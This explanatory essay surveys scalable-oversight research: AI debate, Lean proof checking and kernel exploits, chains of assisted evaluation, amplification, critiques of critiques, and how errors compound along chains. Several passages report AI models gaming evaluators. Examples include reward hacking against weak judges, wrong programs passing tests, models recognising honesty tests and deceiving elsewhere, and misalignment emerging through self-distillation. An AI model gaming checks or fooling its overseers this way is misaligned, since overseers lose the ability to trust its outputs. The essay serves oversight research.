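Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who heard a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard a single adviser that was wrong half the time. Debate clearly improved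 judgments, but the debate group started ten points lower. Each group had fewer than a hundred people, so chance could explain the nine-point difference between their final scores.

Carro and colleagues found that combining several people's answers after a debate, with more weight given to confident answers, improved accuracy somewhat, to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

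Carro and colleagues also put the questions to five commercial AI models, all weaker than the debater. Before reading any debate, these models were right between 85% and 93% of the time. Asking any one of them would have produced far more right answers than holding a debate in front of people. Reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

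Khan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their human judges were 88% accurate with debate, but an AI judge that could read the stories scored 92.5% on questions from the same benchmark. None of these experiments used expert judges, and none showed that people with a debate were more accurate than a strong model. None tested this directly by letting one group of people consult a strong model that chose its own answer. Researchers also need questions with known answers to score judges, and a strong model is likely to know those answers too. Deferring to the model would be much less accurate on questions it can't answer or would answer dishonestly.

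Debate may be more useful for training models than for helping people with single questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong solutions, much as Wen and colleagues' models did with human raters, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. Adding a critic, the same model under different instructions, raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

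This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, the critic's objections grew longer and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain a real error.

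## Checks that a machine can carry out exactly

Some answers come with evidence that is very easy to check, even when the system that found them is far more capable than the person checking them. Length, confidence and well-chosen phrases, which can sway the judge in a debate, don't affect such a check.

### Answers that carry their own check

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a product of two large primes, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) that Eric Lu of the company Cognition then factored an 862-bit number with an AI coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

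An 896-bit number has 270 digits, and its two factors have about 135 each. Multiplying them takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a person could do on paper in a week or two and a computer can do almost instantly. The judge doesn't need to know how the factoring software works or whether the agent described its work honestly. But the multiplication confirms only the factors, not Weis's further claim that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors can now break 1024-bit keys. Judging that claim takes knowledge of hardware and costs.

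A puzzle about US encryption standards also had an answer that a machine could check exactly. The standards use elliptic curves derived from "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency had supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a hidden backdoor. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had traced the seeds in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he reproduced the result.

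The check is to run the generator from the claimed starting time and compare its output with the published seeds. A seed has 160 bits, so someone who tried a trillion starting times would have less than one chance in 10^36 of matching it by accident. Anthropic also concludes that a backdoor is now much less plausible. That conclusion still takes judgement, because the agency could in principle have tried many starting times and kept the seeds it liked.

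### How Lean checks a proof

Few theorems have a certificate as short as a pair of factors, but a proof can serve as a certificate if its author writes out every step in enough detail for a program to check. Most mathematicians who write such proofs use Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013.

An invented example shows the parts. A number is perfect if the divisors smaller than itself add up to it, as with 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have long asked whether an odd number can be perfect. Suppose an AI system announces that none can, and supplies a Lean proof that begins like this:

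```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n

theorem no_odd_perfect (n : ℕ) (h : n > 1) (odd : Odd n) : ¬ IsPerfect n
```

The first line is a definition. The second is the statement, that no odd number above 1 is perfect, and the proof follows it.

Lean treats a proof as a program. A proof of "if A, then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks that every piece of the program receives exactly the kind of input it requires. One of the ChatGPT proofs that First Proof's referees rejected used a result about almost every starting point as if it covered every one. The kernel would reject that step because a proof of the weaker claim is the wrong kind of input. The kernel applies the same rules whether a student or a language model wrote the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes this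 as moving trust from the producer to the checker.

The kernel would also accept a proof of the theorem above, but that proof would be worthless because the definition is wrong. It uses `divisors`, which in Lean includes the number itself, instead of `properDivisors`. The divisors of any n above 1 include both 1 and n, so they add up to at least n + 1. No number above 1, odd or even, meets this definition, and the proof takes a few lines. Someone who doubted the definition could expose the mistake by asking for a Lean proof that 6 is perfect.

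### What people still have to judge

Some mistakes in a statement are harmless because they make it impossible to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Buzzard's blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. In that version, a³ + b³ can never equal c³, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it. The mistake about perfect numbers is more dangerous because it makes the theorem easier to prove.

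In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Taylor estimates that about ten hours of classes taught him to read formal statements well enough to check with confidence that AI had formalised his own papers correctly. He already knew the subject and could build on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that human experts have checked. Outside Mathlib, the statement alone can be very long. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of new code.

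Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean. The essential definitions take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked those of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the list would be incomplete and the proof would have failed. But the proof would not reveal a mistake that made the result easier to prove. A wrong definition in a shared library can also undermine every later theorem that uses it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that a badly run effort to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

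Experts can also disagree about what the right statement is. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a mathematical object. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists then checked the Lean version and were satisfied that it corresponded to the problem, though they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page ordinary-language proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official description of the prize problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. Running the kernel again won't settle the dispute, because both sides can agree that the Lean proof is valid.

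The axioms are easier to check. Mathlib uses three standard axioms, and Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. A cheat could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one step, but the added axiom would appear on the list.

The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar discovered that a malicious program could make Lean's kernel accept a proof of anything, even a contradiction. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe the repair. Programmers have written other kernels in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. One of these kernels, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda.

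If three kernels each have a one in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular faulty proof, and their bugs are independent, the chance that all three accept it is one in a billion. This calculation holds for honest mistakes, but not if the author searches for a faulty proof that all three will accept, which AI may do. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that if you give AI systems a goal, "they will cheat like crazy".

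### Kepler's spheres

Mathematicians began using formal proof before AI gave them a reason to. Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales proved this with hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. According to the Indian Express, referees for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, spent years on the proof but could not certify the whole of it. Hales therefore looked for a way to have a computer check it.

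The referees had reached the limit of what they could check without finding a fatal error. The formal proof went beyond that limit, but it took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines of proof scripts, or roughly 100 lines per working day. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in September 2026 Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise that theorem, or more than a million lines a day. The line counts exaggerate the difference because AI-written code is often far longer than it needs to be, but the work still took days instead of decades.

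Running the check can take a lot of computing power. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, he put it in a sandbox in case the code did something harmful, and his computer ran out of memory. He was able to compile it after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Checked and unchecked papers

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts included papers with and without formal proofs, and about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify assumptions and update a citation, according to Infobae.

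None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is weak evidence for formal checking because 55% of all the papers had none and the three shared a single error. If errors were equally common in both groups, an error would still have fallen among the unchecked papers more than half the time. A fair comparison would also need to include the fourteen revised papers and allow for the possibility that clearer arguments were easier for OpenAI's model to formalise. A better reason to trust the checked papers is that the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, including one left by a sign error that breaks the argument.

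But the Lean code that comes with a paper doesn't always cover its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main result in every case, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily assume it did.

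A formal proof of the right theorem may also differ from the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team found such a difference in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case the theorem is still proved, but anyone who uses an intermediate step from the paper is relying on something Lean's kernel never checked.

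Papers without code still have to be judged by the old methods. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In Information Age (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Unless a machine has checked the proof, a paper this unclear leaves readers unable to tell whether its result is true.

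### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have real part ½. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean, which would take 201 days to read at one line per second without a break.

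The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Their joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), sets out four checks.

1. The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
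2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported file.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported file, which can't run malicious code.

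Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided set theory is consistent. This answers much of the worry that Kumar's bug raised, because an attacker can't exploit a flaw that the checker provably lacks. People don't have to trust Claude, but they still have to trust whatever checked those formal proofs and the computers involved.

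Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland's tests found that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Sutherland also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a more demanding version of asking for a proof that 6 is perfect, since a theorem that was true only because of a faulty definition would be unlikely to yield those statements.

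The verdict came without an explanation. Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The mathematician Daniel Litt, in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, considers the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but adds that no human understands it yet. People now know whether the hypothesis is true, but they have to wait to use the proof's ideas elsewhere. The wait may be short, since Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has cut the code to some 76,000 lines.

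### Experts who rebuild the proof

Experts can also judge a machine's proof by reworking it in a simpler form. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams did this in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Familiar methods take about n² and n³ steps, respectively. Theorists had assumed that no method could lower either exponent and had based many other results on that assumption. An internal Anthropic model proved them wrong, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened its proof. The exponents fell to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

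Running the new method would be a useless check, because for a list of a billion numbers the lower exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, even if each step takes no longer than before. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers, so the proof has to be checked instead.

An expert who simplifies a proof has to know what each part does and which parts the result doesn't need. Trying to prove a stronger result may also expose a hidden gap in the argument. And because she understands the problem herself, she is likely to notice a statement that doesn't mean what it should. The nine mathematicians who produced a simpler and more general version of the unit distance proof had the same advantages.

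Rebuilding a proof has a lower ceiling than running a kernel, though, because the experts must be able to understand the argument, even if they could never have found it. They also start from the machine's version and may carry over a plausible but flawed step without questioning it. Lean would catch that step, and the experts would catch a badly chosen definition, so using both methods protects against more mistakes than using either one twice.

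### What a formal statement can cover

Formal verification began with software, and some important properties of programs are easy to state. A programmer can prove that code never reads memory it shouldn't, or that it computes a certain function for every input, including the vast majority that no test will try. De Moura told Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that such proofs used to cost ten times as much as writing the program, so they were worth doing only in critical areas such as cryptography. Engineers also verify chip designs, and researchers in France have used formal methods to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits, as Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. If AI makes the proofs cheap, choosing which properties to prove will be a larger share of the work.

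That choice can go wrong even for simple programs. Suppose a sorting program is required only to give output in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement for every input. The requirement should also have included that the output contain the same items as the input. Wrong programs can pass even more easily when a test suite replaces the proof. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a model learned to write wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote.

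In science, a proof can establish what follows from a theory or a set of measurements, but not that the theory describes the world or that the laboratory recorded its measurements honestly. The same limit applies to policy advice. A program can check exactly whether a forecast of tax revenue follows from the assumption that a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts sales by 4%. But the judge mostly needs to know whether smokers will behave that way, which takes evidence about people.

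Some safety properties of AI systems can be stated formally, such as a rule that a program in a sandbox can't open a network connection. A proof that the software follows this rule would assume that the hardware works as described. Nobody has a comparably formal definition of "doesn't deceive its users". A developer could substitute something measurable, such as failing fewer than 1% of a set of honesty tests, but a model that recognises the tests could pass them and still deceive people elsewhere.

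Even the measurable version needs a careful reader, because Lean has to give every division a value and by convention treats anything divided by zero as zero. If a developer defines the failure rate as failures divided by tests, an untested model has a failure rate of 0/0, which Lean evaluates to 0. Lean's kernel would then accept a proof that the model fails fewer than 1% of its tests.

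## Chains in which each evaluation rests on the last

A machine can check a proof that a program never opens a network connection, but it can't prove that a novel is good or that a city's new bus network will suit its passengers. People may need an AI assistant they already trust to judge such work when it comes from a system that knows more than they do. They could then use that assistant to approve a stronger system, use that system to help judge an even stronger one, and so on. This is a *chain of assisted evaluation*, and each approval is a link.

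AI companies have a practical reason to want such chains, because frontier models now help develop their successors, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) outlines how a company might organise one. Copies of the current model and human researchers estimate the probability that the next model isn't scheming, or secretly working against its developers. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the next model, which then helps assess the one after it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading company has been documented using such scalable oversight methods in production. The evidence about chains therefore comes mostly from theory and small experiments.

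### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*. A person splits a question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of an AI system and combines the answers. At the start the system answers at random, so the person does all the useful work. Developers then train the system to give the team's answer without splitting the question. The person and several copies of the improved system make a better team, whose answers train the system further.

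In their main example, the question is which of two designs for a public transit system is better. The person might ask:

- Which design is more useful? This splits into which routes and passengers each design serves badly, how many people would use it and how often it would break down.
- Which costs more? This splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The construction question splits again into finding comparable projects, estimating what they cost and working out how this one differs.
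- What could go wrong with each design?

She then has to decide how much extra money a more reliable service is worth. The system is meant to learn such value judgements from how she combines the answers. The alternative is to build transit systems and wait ten years for each result.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five mathematical puzzles. In one, a rule sends each of 64 numbers to another, and the system must find where a number ends up when the rule is applied up to 63 times. A system that can follow the rule for 20 steps can follow it for 40 by answering twice, starting the second time from its first answer. The system learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

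However, a program split the tasks in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether people can split real ones. The experiment also showed accuracy falling in two places. The team was slightly less accurate on harder questions than the system was on easier ones, because the team needed several correct answers from the system to answer one harder question. The system was also less accurate than the team it imitated.

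Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which applies the same idea to ratings. As in RLHF, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, but people rate with help from systems already trained this way.

One example is an AI system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every novel would take the raters too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can train the assistants by rating their work directly. The raters then use the assistants' reports to score the novels.

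Leike and colleagues warn that the list of jobs has to cover everything that matters, because training may make any neglected aspect worse. For example, none of the four assistants above would notice that a novel had copied its plot from another author. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI system propose the list and another look for omissions.

### The argument by induction

Both proposals rely on an argument that resembles proof by induction, the method mathematicians use to prove a statement for every whole number.

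1. People can reliably judge the first assistant.
2. With help from a reliable assistant, people can reliably judge a slightly stronger system.
3. Training on reliable verdicts produces a reliable system, which can serve as the next assistant.
4. Therefore every system in the chain is reliable, however strong it becomes.

People can probably judge the first assistant if it has a narrow job, such as checking grammar. But that assistant must also stay reliable on the work it is given later in the chain. For example, people might approve a summariser after testing it on published novels, then use it on novels written by a system trained to win high ratings. Christiano and colleagues likewise say that the questions used in training must cover every subquestion the team will ask.

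Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's answers to some difficulties seemed to make others worse. He saw no single set-up in which the whole scheme would work. The size of the pieces may be an example. Smaller pieces are easier for people to judge and for a model to imitate, but together they are more likely to miss something important.

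### Splitting work among people

Ought, a research non-profit, tested whether tasks can be split up by giving the pieces to different people. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a 2018 experiment with 103 programmers. Each worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new to the problem. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The groups spent 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and solved four.

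One player recalls spending an entire ten-minute turn reading ten pages of notes. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left them a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, one wrong line of code was still in the program when it reached the 41st player, because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the error.

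The players had little practice, and nobody ran a controlled comparison with people working alone. Amplification can also tolerate a lot of inefficiency, since the team only has to do somewhat better than one copy of the system. The wrong line of code is more worrying, because giving more people ten minutes each with it didn't expose the mistake.

Ought then switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers. *What we do and why* (2019) describes a set-up in which two experts give rival answers to a question about a music review, and one of them is trying to mislead the judge. The judge can read only 650 characters but can ask up to six questions. A new judge decides which expert answered each question honestly, and can ask six more. If every judge used all six, three rounds would produce 258 questions. One contest ran for over two months, took 195 assignments by 22 people and never reached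 a verdict. Ought therefore had the experts agree on one branch of questions to examine, as in a debate. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

The next experiment, from Ought (2020), used short arguments about film reviews. An expert who had read a review made a claim about it and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and a claim passed only if the judges' combined ratings cleared a threshold at every step.

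Judges passed 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so they were right 69% of the time. Accuracy was 65% when the arguments had quotations but no subclaims, and 55% when judges saw only the claim. But Ought chose the pass marks afterwards to suit these results, and three other choices gave between 55% and 67%. Requiring every step to pass also makes it hard for sound arguments to succeed. If judges reject 10% of sound steps, a sound four-step argument passes only 66% of the time.

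Ought examined nine false claims that passed under another choice of pass marks. In eight of them, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. The clues to their real age were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could refute the claim, but someone who had read the whole review could easily have rejected it.

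AI systems can have similar trouble. *DAR* (2026) tested models on problems that require applying written rules. On a set called Airline, GPT-5.1 was right 86% of the time when it answered directly, but only 12.5% of the time when it coordinated copies of itself. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. These models were not specially trained to delegate, and *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach agents to benefit from delegation. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it is still an open question which tasks can be split usefully and how to split them without losing sight of the purpose of oversight.

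### Critiques of critiques

A judge could also leave the task undivided and examine other people's judgements of it. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) proposed that judging a critique is easier than writing one, just as judging an answer is often easier than producing one. If this holds at every level, people could supervise a system by judging critiques of critiques when they can no longer judge its answers directly.

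The experiment involved 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others read two of these answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the next level, people read two of these critiques and the original answers, then gave their own answer. Everyone had up to 20 minutes per question at each level.

A critique of critiques takes more work than a single answer, so higher accuracy might just reflect the extra effort. Wen, Lou and colleagues therefore compared it with two majority votes that took about as much work. A critique of critiques requires two answers, two critiques and a final judgement. One vote used five separate answers, and the other used two answers followed by three critiques. The last column shows whichever vote did better.

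| Questions | Answers | Critiques | Critiques of critiques | Best vote with equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level on every set, but most of the gain disappears when effort is held equal. Critiques of critiques beat the best vote by four percentage points in mathematics and by less than two elsewhere. One question is worth about 1.6 points, so the lead in mathematics is fewer than three questions.

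A third level of critique raised accuracy to 93.8% in mathematics and 67.2% in English, compared with 91.2% and 63.3% for the best votes with equal effort. The most common answer in the material the judges had read was right only 87.5% of the time in mathematics and 60.2% in English, so they weren't simply counting opinions. They also needed no more time at the higher levels, and on Chinese reading the average time fell from 18 minutes to 10.

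The researchers then had two AI models, the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, write the answers and critiques for harder questions, on which the models outperformed people. The last column shows the accuracy of the AI's own critiques of critiques, which is the deference baseline for the third level.

| Questions and model | People alone | People judging AI answers | People judging AI critiques | People judging AI critiques of critiques | AI critiques of critiques |
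|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics, large | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| English, small | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 64.8% |
| English, large | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% |

The third level lowered accuracy by one to three questions in three cases and raised it by five in the fourth. Average accuracy was 64.5% at the second level and 64.1% at the third, so the extra level made no clear difference. At the third level, people beat the deference baseline in three of the four cases, but by at most 3.9 points, or two or three questions. The tests included no comparison with votes of equal effort.

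When AI models judged AI output, critiques seldom improved on the original answers. Qwen2.5-14B mostly followed the answers it was supposed to check. Its critiques were right 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, 55.5% when only one was right, and 1.1% when both were wrong.

These experiments test only part of what a chain requires. In the human-only test, the judges were about as capable as the people they judged, and nobody tried to mislead them. They could always see the original question, so a judge who distrusted every critique could work out the answer herself. Multiple-choice questions are also easier to judge than a long proof or a transit plan. In the AI tests, the researchers removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. This left out the errors that every copy of a model makes, which are probably the hardest for people to catch through its critiques.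 Nobody trained a new system on the verdicts, either.

### What training passes on

A strong model trained on a weaker judge's verdicts may learn the judge's mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its mathematical framework, training a strong model on a weak model's labels doesn't give a consistent estimator, so the result need not approach the truth even with unlimited labels. In an experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

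Good training material may not be enough to keep a model safe either. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes models that started from safe examples and trained repeatedly on their own output. They became less safe over successive rounds, although the initial model had not appeared unsafe. A judge who correctly approved each of those first examples could still have helped produce an unsafe model. The effect has so far appeared in two families of models with up to 32 billion parameters.

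Training can filter out bad critiques when the correct answers are known. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's answers, and the strong model revises them. A critique stays in the training data only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful. This filter can't work above the ceiling of reliable evaluation, because nobody has the correct answers there.

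AI systems might also repair faults before they reach the next link. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap on ten kinds of misbehaviour. On deception by Gemma-2-2B, a small model, it closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. In that case, a strong system repaired a much weaker one, whereas in a chain the weaker system would have to repair its stronger successor.

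### How errors compound

Ordinary induction needs every step to be exactly true. If a step is only very likely to be true, the conclusion becomes less certain with each link. Let c be the chance that a link passes a corrupting mistake when everything before it is sound, and suppose that one such mistake spoils all later links. The chance that n links stay clean is then

(1 − c)^n.

If c is 2%, ten links stay clean about 82% of the time, and 34 links about half the time. If an outside check catches a share d of the mistakes, and people fix them before continuing, the chance becomes

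(1 − c(1 − d))^n.

A check that catches half the mistakes raises the figure for ten links to about 90%.

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real chain. A constant rate may also be too optimistic, because each new system is harder to judge. If the rate rose by one percentage point per link, from 1% at the first to 10% at the tenth, the chain would be free of errors only 57% of the time.

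Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes grow or die away from one link to the next. Suppose that if one assistant has error rate e, the next has error rate ae + b, where a is the proportion of the old error that carries over and b is the new error. If b is 0.1 percentage points, the error rate after ten links is about 0.2% if half of the old error carries over each time, 1% if all of it does, and 11% if the old error grows by half at each link.

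Random errors tend to cancel out. A rater who sometimes presses the wrong button doesn't favour any particular kind of answer, so training on thousands of ratings averages out most of her mistakes. Christiano points out that a judge who fails 1% of the time changes an action's average reward by only about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. A system trained on that reward should still avoid very bad actions.

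Errors add up when they all point the same way. If each assistant overrates long reports by one more point than the last, the bias reaches ten points after ten links. If the extra point were equally likely to favour long or short reports at each link, the typical bias would be only about three points (the square root of ten).

A bad assistant can also hide its own faults unintentionally. If it fails to notice invented quotations, it will pass essays that contain them, and it may later help approve a successor that invents them. Qwen's critiques almost never recovered when both answers were wrong, which shows how easily an AI judge can repeat an error. Training one model both to do the work and to grade it creates a similar danger. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) warns that rewarding both jobs for success on the task could raise the grades without improving the work, so its method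 trains the grading on a separate signal.

The chance of recovery therefore matters as much as the chance of corruption. If c is 2% and each link has a 20% chance of repairing a corrupted chain, about 91% of links will be sound in the long run (0.20/0.22). If corrupted assistants hide their faults so well that the chance of repair is zero, a long enough chain will almost certainly end up corrupted.

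### Reliability amplification

Amplification makes failures more common if one bad answer can spoil the team's result. If ten copies of a system each fail 1% of the time, the team fails almost 10% of the time. If the next system copies the team, including its failures, a team of ten such systems fails 63% of the time. In 2016 Christiano proposed *reliability amplification* to counter this by using some of the copies to check one another.

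Three copies discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy votes for every proposal it approves of, and the team picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being bad, exactly one is bad about 3% of the time, and two or more are bad only about 0.03% of the time. When one is bad, a random choice among the three proposals would pick its proposal one time in three, so the overall failure rate would still be about 1%. If the good copies recognise the bad proposal often enough that it wins only one time in ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

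The good copies have to recognise one another's proposals as good, which may be hard when a question has many acceptable answers. If a plan has several steps, the copy whose first step wins may be the only one that knows how to continue, so Christiano wants the copies to develop a shared plan that any of them could carry out. The copies also have to be about equally capable, since a much cleverer bad copy could propose something whose faults the others can't see.

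Discussion and voting leave each copy less time for the task, so the team becomes more reliable but less capable. The method works only if further rounds of ordinary amplification can restore the lost capability without undoing the gain in reliability. Christiano thought this plausible but far from certain. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk on a related method, the speaker describes safety guarantees that hold when most of the models are good, but has no answer for how developers should get good models.

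The calculation with three copies also assumes that they fail independently. But copies of one assistant share any fault it acquired in training, so a vote among them can't remove the 2% chance of corruption at each link. Developers could train several assistants separately, but even that may not make their errors independent. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested groups of reward models, including groups whose members had separate initial training. Systems trained against these groups still learned to get high scores for poor work, because all the reward models in a group made similar errors.

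## Keeping assisted evaluation tied to ground truth

If three AI assistants approve a proof, they may all be right or may all have missed the same flaw, and their verdicts look the same either way. To tell the difference, people need an *anchor*, an item or test with known ground truth for checking the evaluators independently.

### Two panels with the same blind spot

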